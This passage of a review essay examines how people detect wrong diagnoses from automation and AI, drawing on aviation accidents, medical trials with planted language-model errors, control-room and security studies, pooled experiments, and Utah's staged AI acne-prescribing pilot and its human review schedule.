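Skraaning and Jamieson (2024) argued that experiments on automation use too narrow a range of failures, and used aviation accidents to build a broader classification. It has three categories of automation failure, and a fourth for human and organizational mistakes:

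- Elementary failures are losses of function, for example when an automatic system loses power.
- Systemic failures include automation that receives bad sensor data, operates outside the conditions it was designed for, or hides the failure of a component.
- Breakdowns in interaction include hidden modes and a poor division of authority between people and machines.
- Human and organizational slips and misconceptions include switching automation off by accident and failing to train operators to use it.

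The article drew fifteen commentaries. In one of them, Mumaw collected aviation incidents and accidents, which Skraaning and Jamieson then sorted into their categories. They placed Eastern 401 in the fourth category, as a case of automation switched off by accident, and Air Transat 236 among the systemic failures, as a case of automation hiding a component failure. Dekker and Woods attributed the 737 MAX accidents partly to bad inputs to automation that had great authority over the aircraft.

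Loft questioned whether the categories were distinct. For example, automation that misleads an operator because of a programming fault could look the same as automation that does so because of a badly designed display. Skraaning and Jamieson replied that they had grouped failures by mechanism, not by their effect on the operator. This makes the classification more useful to an engineer looking for a repair than to an operator deciding whether to believe a message. Van Paassen and colleagues argued that any loss of support or wrong behaviour is a failure to the person using the automation, even if every component works as designed.

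The commentaries mostly supported the complaint about experiments. Kanaan and Donmez applied the classification to 93 failures in research on automated driving. They counted 82 as breakdowns in interaction, mainly unexpected or hidden modes, and found only two studies that used systemic failures. Loft added that participants usually face a fixed number of randomly timed failures, so they cannot learn when the automation is likely to go wrong. Pilots and other experienced operators often can, because its reliability depends on the situation. How often people accept wrong advice in the laboratory may therefore be a poor guide to accidents like Air Transat 236, in which the automation hid a fault and the operator had to find it from other readings.

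### Hindsight and missing successes

Accident investigators know the outcome, and Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who know the outcome of an event consider it more predictable than people who do not. Anyone who knows that Air Transat 236 had a broken fuel pipe will see each reading as a sign of a leak. The pilots saw a fuel loss that seemed too large to be real, strange oil readings and engines that ran normally, and a computer fault could have seemed a better explanation. A fair test would give other crews the same readings, sometimes with a leak and sometimes with a faulty computer, and count how often they identified the cause correctly.

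Investigators also study mainly the cases that ended badly. Suppose crews see 1,000 implausible fuel readings, of which 980 are computer faults and 20 are real leaks. If every crew distrusts the reading, 980 will be right and will probably never appear in an accident report. The other 20 might, and a reader of those reports would conclude that distrusting the instruments is always a mistake. Acting on every such reading might still be wise, because a crash is so much worse than a diversion. But judging that requires knowing how much harm each outcome does and how many of the 1,000 readings were faults, and the 20 accidents don't show either.

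Accident reports cannot provide the rates in the break-even formula. To estimate how often operators reject wrong diagnoses, a researcher would have to count the wrong diagnoses they caught. To estimate how often operators reject right diagnoses, the researcher would also need to count the right ones they accepted. Few cases of either kind lead to an investigation.

Some successes become known only because a disaster follows. The day before Lion Air 610 crashed, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same false sensor signal. With an extra pilot in the cockpit, they switched off the electric motor that was moving the tail and reached their destination. In 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio nuclear plant similar in design to Three Mile Island. Its operators also reduced the emergency water at first, but they found the open valve after about 20 minutes. Their problem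 was easier because the reactor was running at only 9 percent power, so the comparison does not show that they were better operators.

Even a thorough investigation may lack evidence about what the crew believed. Qantas 32's voice recorder kept only the last two hours of sound. One engine could not be shut down for about three hours after landing, so the recorder overwrote the crew's discussion of the first messages. Air Transat 236's surviving voice recording began after the pilots had considered the leak procedure. For both flights, investigators had to combine instrument data with the memories of pilots who by then knew which indications had been true.

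## Studies of people checking AI diagnoses

Experiments can supply the rates that accident reports lack. Most experiments on how people check modern AI come from medicine. The aid may be a program that marks suspicious spots on a scan, or a language model such as ChatGPT that generates a diagnosis with a fluent written justification. The people checking it are doctors, who have trained for years to make the same diagnosis.

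### Wrong advice about scans

Much of the later work starts from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes in detail. Twenty-seven radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. They saw suggested grades that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated the product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

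The first two columns of figures in the table are the study's results. The last two follow from them by calculation.

| Radiologists | Correct after right advice | Correct after wrong advice | Correct with 28 right and 12 wrong suggestions | Break-even reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% | 49% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% | 57% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% | 72% |

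The earlier formula gives the break-even reliability. Accuracy after wrong advice is the share of mistakes corrected (dm), and the error rate after right advice is the share of right answers spoiled, f(1 − m). An inexperienced reader's check would therefore lower the accuracy of any aid that was right more than about half the time. The simulated aid was right on 70 percent of the last 40 mammograms, and only the very experienced readers did better than they would have by copying it.

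These break-even figures are probably too low for most real decisions. Radiologists often disagree by one grade, and the difference does not always matter to the patient, since grades 1 and 2 both lead to routine screening. The drop in accuracy after wrong advice is harder to dismiss, and it was more than a third even among the very experienced readers.

Experience protected readers better in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI markings. Some of the markings were false alarms, such as a harmless widening where an artery branches. Inexperienced readers rated these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19.

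A marked artery may be easier to check than a suggested grade. The reader can look at one place and recognise a harmless variant, whereas a BI-RADS grade sums up a whole image and gives the reader no specific finding to reject. But each group contributed only 30 readings of these scans, so the result for the very experienced readers could easily be due to chance.

Warnings seem to help as little with AI diagnoses as they did in the space capsule. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, clinicians reading chest X-rays, including experts, followed wrong AI advice even when told that the system was unreliable. Imaging aids can still be useful overall. In *Evaluation of the performance of radiologists assisted by AI*, radiologists looking for liver tumours on CT scans worked faster and found more tumours with the AI, without raising more false alarms.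 That study compared reading with and without a real aid, so it measures the aid's net benefit but not how readers handle its mistakes.

### What a false positive costs in time and tests

Rejecting wrong advice usually takes a little longer. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography* cites Mehrizi and colleagues, who found that readers spent an average of 89 seconds on cases where they overcame a wrong AI suggestion, compared with 79 seconds overall.

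*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a study of Germany's screening programme, reports a much larger difference. The software tagged some mammograms as normal, and its "safety net" prompted radiologists to look again when they had passed a mammogram it rated highly suspicious. The median reading time was 16 seconds for mammograms tagged normal, 30 seconds for those with no tag, and 99 seconds for those that set off the safety net. False alarms cannot account for all the extra time, because some of the flagged mammograms showed real cancers and many were presumably difficult to read.

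The same study gives a rare estimate of what human checking adds in routine work. The researchers calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the 57 percent of mammograms that the software tagged as normal. The programme would still have detected 16.7 percent more cancers than the comparison group without AI and called back 15 percent fewer women for further tests. Checking the mammograms tagged normal therefore contributed little to the advantage over ordinary screening, though it may still have found a few cancers that the software missed, which would matter to the women concerned.

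Radiologists who accept a false positive lose no time on it, but other people have to deal with the consequences. In the aneurysm study, readers of every level worked faster with the AI, but the inexperienced ones recommended more follow-up examinations when it raised a false alarm. A hospital that timed its radiologists would record the time they saved, but not the scanner time used for unneeded tests or the burden on patients. The ship's operator, by contrast, has to deal with a wrong diagnosis directly, since the water stays hot after the spare pump starts.

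### Wrong advice from language models

*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the protocol for a trial with doctors in Pakistan, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* gives the results. The 44 doctors had all completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ordinary references and recommendations from the language model ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors received the model's recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

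Reviewers scored the doctors' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in. Doctors who were given unchanged recommendations averaged 84.9 percent, and those whose recommendations included planted errors averaged 73.3 percent. The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5 percent of cases in the first group and 76.1 percent in the second.

The second group's figures mix three sound recommendations with three flawed ones. If these doctors did as well as the first group on the sound ones, they were right on only about 62 percent of the flawed ones. That would put the break-even reliability of their checking at roughly 87 percent. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70 percent of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so some of these doctors never saw the wrong advice, and those who did probably fared worse. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether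 doctors did worse with flawed recommendations than they would have with none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did make that comparison and found that wrong AI advice pushed accuracy well below the unaided level.

Doctors can also make too little use of a good model. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave half of 50 American doctors access to GPT-4. Those doctors scored 76 percent on diagnostic reasoning, and those with only conventional resources scored 74 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The doctors with GPT-4 were not reliably faster either. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

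The two trials are consistent. A doctor may follow a model's plausible mistake on one case and overrule its correct answer on the next, because both look like ordinary disagreements. In terms of the formula, these doctors rejected too few wrong diagnoses and too many right ones.

### Whether explanations help

An explanation could make a wrong diagnosis more convincing, or it could reveal where the reasoning fails. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this with 101 American radiologists and 20 published cases. Each case included a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. One group had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's answer in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a single diagnosis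 with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left GPT-4's own mistakes in place and added none.

Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than the group without AI, 7.2 points higher than the group that saw only the diagnosis and 9.7 points higher than the group that saw the list. The ranges in the next table cover cases with both correct and incorrect explanations.

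| What the radiologist saw | GPT-4's own accuracy | Followed a right diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five | 65% (first on the list) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists judge when to follow the model. Radiologists who saw the reasoning accepted clearly fewer mistakes than those who saw the list, but those who saw only a diagnosis followed wrong ones just as rarely. Reasoning did better than a bare diagnosis because radiologists accepted right answers more often and because GPT-4 itself got one more case right when it had to reason in steps.

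There is another reason to doubt that the radiologists were checking the reasoning. They accepted correct diagnoses 94.0 percent of the time when the reasoning contained an error and 90.8 percent of the time when it was sound. Perhaps they recognised the disease in the image and skimmed the reasoning. The acceptance rate for wrong diagnoses with reasoning is also based on only four cases.

Step-by-step reasoning still performed best after the researchers adjusted statistically for the model's differing accuracy across formats. They then looked only at cases where the model was right in all three formats or wrong in all three. The radiologists scored 94.0 percent on these cases with reasoning, 95.8 with the list and 89.6 with the diagnosis alone, and reasoning had no significant advantage. This comparison leaves out the cases where the format changed the model's answer, and a good explanation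 might have mattered most in those cases.

The list did surprisingly badly with wrong diagnoses, given that doctors are taught to consider several possibilities. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diseases looks complete, so radiologists stop thinking of others. A list that omits the true cause could mislead a ship's operator in the same way. An operator who chooses carefully between a failed pump, a leaking pipe and a faulty thermostat will still be wrong if the cause is a blocked inlet.

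In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, doctors saw a model's answer before their second attempt at diagnosing each case and its reasoning before their third. When the model's answer was biased, their second answers often stayed the same or got worse, and seeing the reasoning did not correct this. The estimate is extremely imprecise, with a confidence interval for the odds ratio that runs from about 6 to almost 6,000.

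A written argument may help least with rare diseases, because few doctors know enough to find the flaw in it. An explanation is most useful when it names something the reader can check independently. An operator told that "the pump has failed because its speed reads zero" can check the gauge or, better, listen to the pump, whereas "the pattern is typical of pump failure" only restates the model's conclusion.

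### Stated confidence and diagnosing first

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, tested whether a warning on individual cases could help. The 72 doctors, all with AI training, diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. For every doctor, the advice contained three planted errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. The rating was an average from three language models of different families. This half scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the other (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

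This is the most encouraging result for a designer, because the traffic light applies to the particular case and doesn't require constant vigilance. The light also came from outside the model that gave the advice, so it was a cross-check and not just the model's own confidence. It may work less well on natural errors. The researchers inserted the mistakes, so there was no reason for the other three models to share them. If ChatGPT misses a disease because its symptoms are misleading, the other models may miss it too, and then the light will be green. The trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so we can't tell which of them produced the effect.

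If doctors make a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, their first judgement stays independent, but good advice may become less useful to them. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic aids in which suggestions improved accuracy when doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis but helped little afterwards. A doctor who has already settled on an answer is probably harder to persuade. If so, diagnosing first leads doctors to reject more of the AI's diagnoses, both wrong and right.

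The procedure therefore suits an aid of moderate accuracy, or a decision where following a wrong diagnosis would be disastrous. In the blood-disorder study, however, doctors made a first attempt before they saw the model's answer, and some still did worse after seeing a biased answer. In Berger and colleagues' method, a second person who has not already taken a side resolves disagreements.

### Control rooms and security desks

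Medical trials are of little use for studying lockup, because the doctor handles one case at a time and nothing else deteriorates meanwhile. Control rooms would be a better place to study both lockup and false diagnoses, but researchers have so far produced more designs for AI aids there than measurements of how people handle wrong advice.

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, ran an experiment with 92 people in a simulated formaldehyde plant. Four equal groups each dealt with three safety events, using paper procedures, on-screen procedures, or an AI system that recommended what to do. Some groups had alarms that showed a priority and others did not. The group with paper procedures and prioritized alarms rated its procedures slightly more helpful than the other groups rated theirs. The article leaves the participants' performance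 for later analysis. Ratings are a poor substitute for performance data, as the space capsule experiment showed when it found a gap between trust and checking.

*Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants* (Cho and Lee, 2026) proposes a display that puts the AI's leading diagnosis in a yellow panel. The operator can open a list of other candidates with confidence levels, the readings behind each one, and a check on whether any sensor looks faulty. The sensor check addresses the problem that most explanations cannot reveal false data. The display also shows how much time remains before the reactor would shut down automatically. That might reduce lockup, since participants in the fire experiment had to guess the urgent fire's deadline. Cho and Lee only designed and built the display, so its effect on operators is unknown. Spitzer and colleagues'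 result suggests testing the list of candidates especially carefully.

Research on autonomous ships is at a similar stage. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) covers 100 studies and proposes a system that estimates a remote operator's state and adjusts how much it explains. This is sensible because an overloaded operator cannot read a page of reasoning, but the system would then determine which doubts the operator doesn't see.

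Computer security has the same problem on a larger scale. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, cite an industry figure of 4,484 alerts a day for the average security team, of which the teams call 83 percent false. They propose that a submarine's computers estimate how busy the crew is from data such as depth, nearby vessels and recent manoeuvres. When the crew is busy, an AI system would handle more minor alerts by itself. They recognise that this could teach sailors to approve whatever remains, so the system would keep every hidden alert for audit and regularly require human review. They present the link between these data and the quality of human review as a hypothesis to test.

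They also cite the only long-term study they know of in a working security centre, by Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025). The analysts in it used language models mainly to interpret what they saw and to gather context, and made the final judgement themselves. Singh, Tariq and colleagues advised that such tools present evidence instead of recommendations.

None of these studies gave people a wrong cause for an incident and counted how many accepted it. Someone explaining an outage or a break-in may be better placed than a doctor to catch a wrong diagnosis, because software engineers can often undo a suspected change and see whether the fault disappears. But each attempt takes time, and an intruder may be active elsewhere on the network while everyone tests the wrong explanation.

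### Pooled results

Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey (2014) pooled 18 experiments on the degree of automation, meaning how much of the work the machine does, from gathering information to choosing and carrying out an action. More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but it worsened situation awareness and performance when the automation failed. These losses were most likely once the automation went beyond analysing information to selecting actions. This fits the results of the icing experiment better than those of the space capsule experiment.

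*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone, the person or the AI. The losses occurred in tasks where people made decisions, and results were better in tasks where they created something, such as text.

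The result of combining people with AI depended largely on which performed better alone. When people did, the combination outperformed them by 0.46 standard deviations, and when the AI did, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Neither explanations nor stated confidence made a significant difference. The break-even formula also predicts that the result will depend heavily on who is more accurate.

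Comparing a person and an AI working together with the better of the two working alone sets a demanding standard. A hospital has to know in advance which is better for its own patients, and results that mix common and unusual cases can hide a group of cases in which the other does better. A pair that does slightly worse than the AI on average might still catch the errors that would kill patients.

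Later trials with language models mostly fit the pooled result. GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' study, including those who read its reasoning, and it outperformed the doctors who used it in Goh and colleagues' study. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites other recent work in which doctors gained more when they had training in AI or when the model was part of a collaborative procedure. It also notes that most randomised trials use written cases. In a real consultation, the doctor decides what to ask and examine, so may have information the model lacks.

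Language models have improved greatly since GPT-4, so more of them may now be above doctors' break-even point. Their remaining mistakes may also be harder to spot, since the obvious ones tend to disappear first.

### The Utah prescribing pilot

In October 2026 Utah began a scheme that reduces human checking in stages as evidence accumulates. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reported that the state allowed an app from Nolla Health to write initial prescriptions for acne. An adult patient answers a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles. The app then scores the acne and chooses from a short list of creams and gels. It may not treat severe acne or prescribe pills, and its safety exclusions include pregnancy and a weakened immune system (Cybernews, *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*). If the app's confidence is too low to recommend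 a treatment, it refers the patient to a doctor (KDXU, *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions*).

Two doctors independently review every prescription for the first 100 patients before it reaches them. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) quotes the company's conditions for moving past this stage: at least 95 percent agreement with the doctors, no serious adverse events, and written approval from the state. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) adds that the app must not miss any "hard stop", meaning a patient who should not receive the drug.

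This is the only stage at which a doctor can stop every wrong prescription before anyone uses it. The doctors can catch a cream that does not suit the acne in the photographs or that conflicts with the patient's answers, but they are unlikely to catch an error in those answers. If a patient does not know she is pregnant, the app and both doctors will make the same mistake, however careful the doctors are.

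The agreement rate may also make the app look better than it is. The doctors approve or reject a prescription the app has already chosen, and the trials with planted errors show that doctors readily accept plausible suggestions. The figure would be fairer if the doctors prescribed for some patients before seeing the app's choice.

A hundred patients are enough to reveal common errors but not rare ones. If the app seriously harmed one patient in 1,000, there would be a 90 percent chance of no such harm among the first 100 and a 61 percent chance of none among the first 500. Another of the state's pilots requires doctors to check more cases at each stage, 250 beforehand and 1,000 afterwards, according to the Utah Department of Commerce.

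From the 101st patient to the 500th, the app sends prescriptions out directly, and a doctor reviews each one afterwards, at least weekly. This review comes too late to prevent the first few days of a wrong treatment, but it can stop the treatment early. That may be good enough for a cream whose usual side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, but it would be useless for a drug that can do lasting harm in one dose. A later review can also use evidence that wasn't available when the app chose the treatment, such as a rash or a lack of improvement. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* describes weekly check-ins with patients, which could provide this evidence.

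After the 500th patient, doctors review only a sample. Bruce and KDXU describe weekly samples, while ABC News, quoting the company, and HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describe a monthly check of 10 percent, or at least 10 percent. Doctors also review every case that involves a side effect or that the app refers to them.

Sampling can estimate how often the app is wrong, but it does little for an individual patient. With a 10 percent sample, nine in ten wrong prescriptions escape review unless something visibly goes wrong. If the app writes 200 prescriptions a month and four are wrong, the doctors would read 20 and have about a one in three chance of finding any of the four. They would notice a large deterioration much sooner. If a software update made a fifth of the prescriptions wrong, a sample of 20 would almost certainly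 include at least one of them. But with monthly sampling, the update could affect patients for weeks before a doctor looked.
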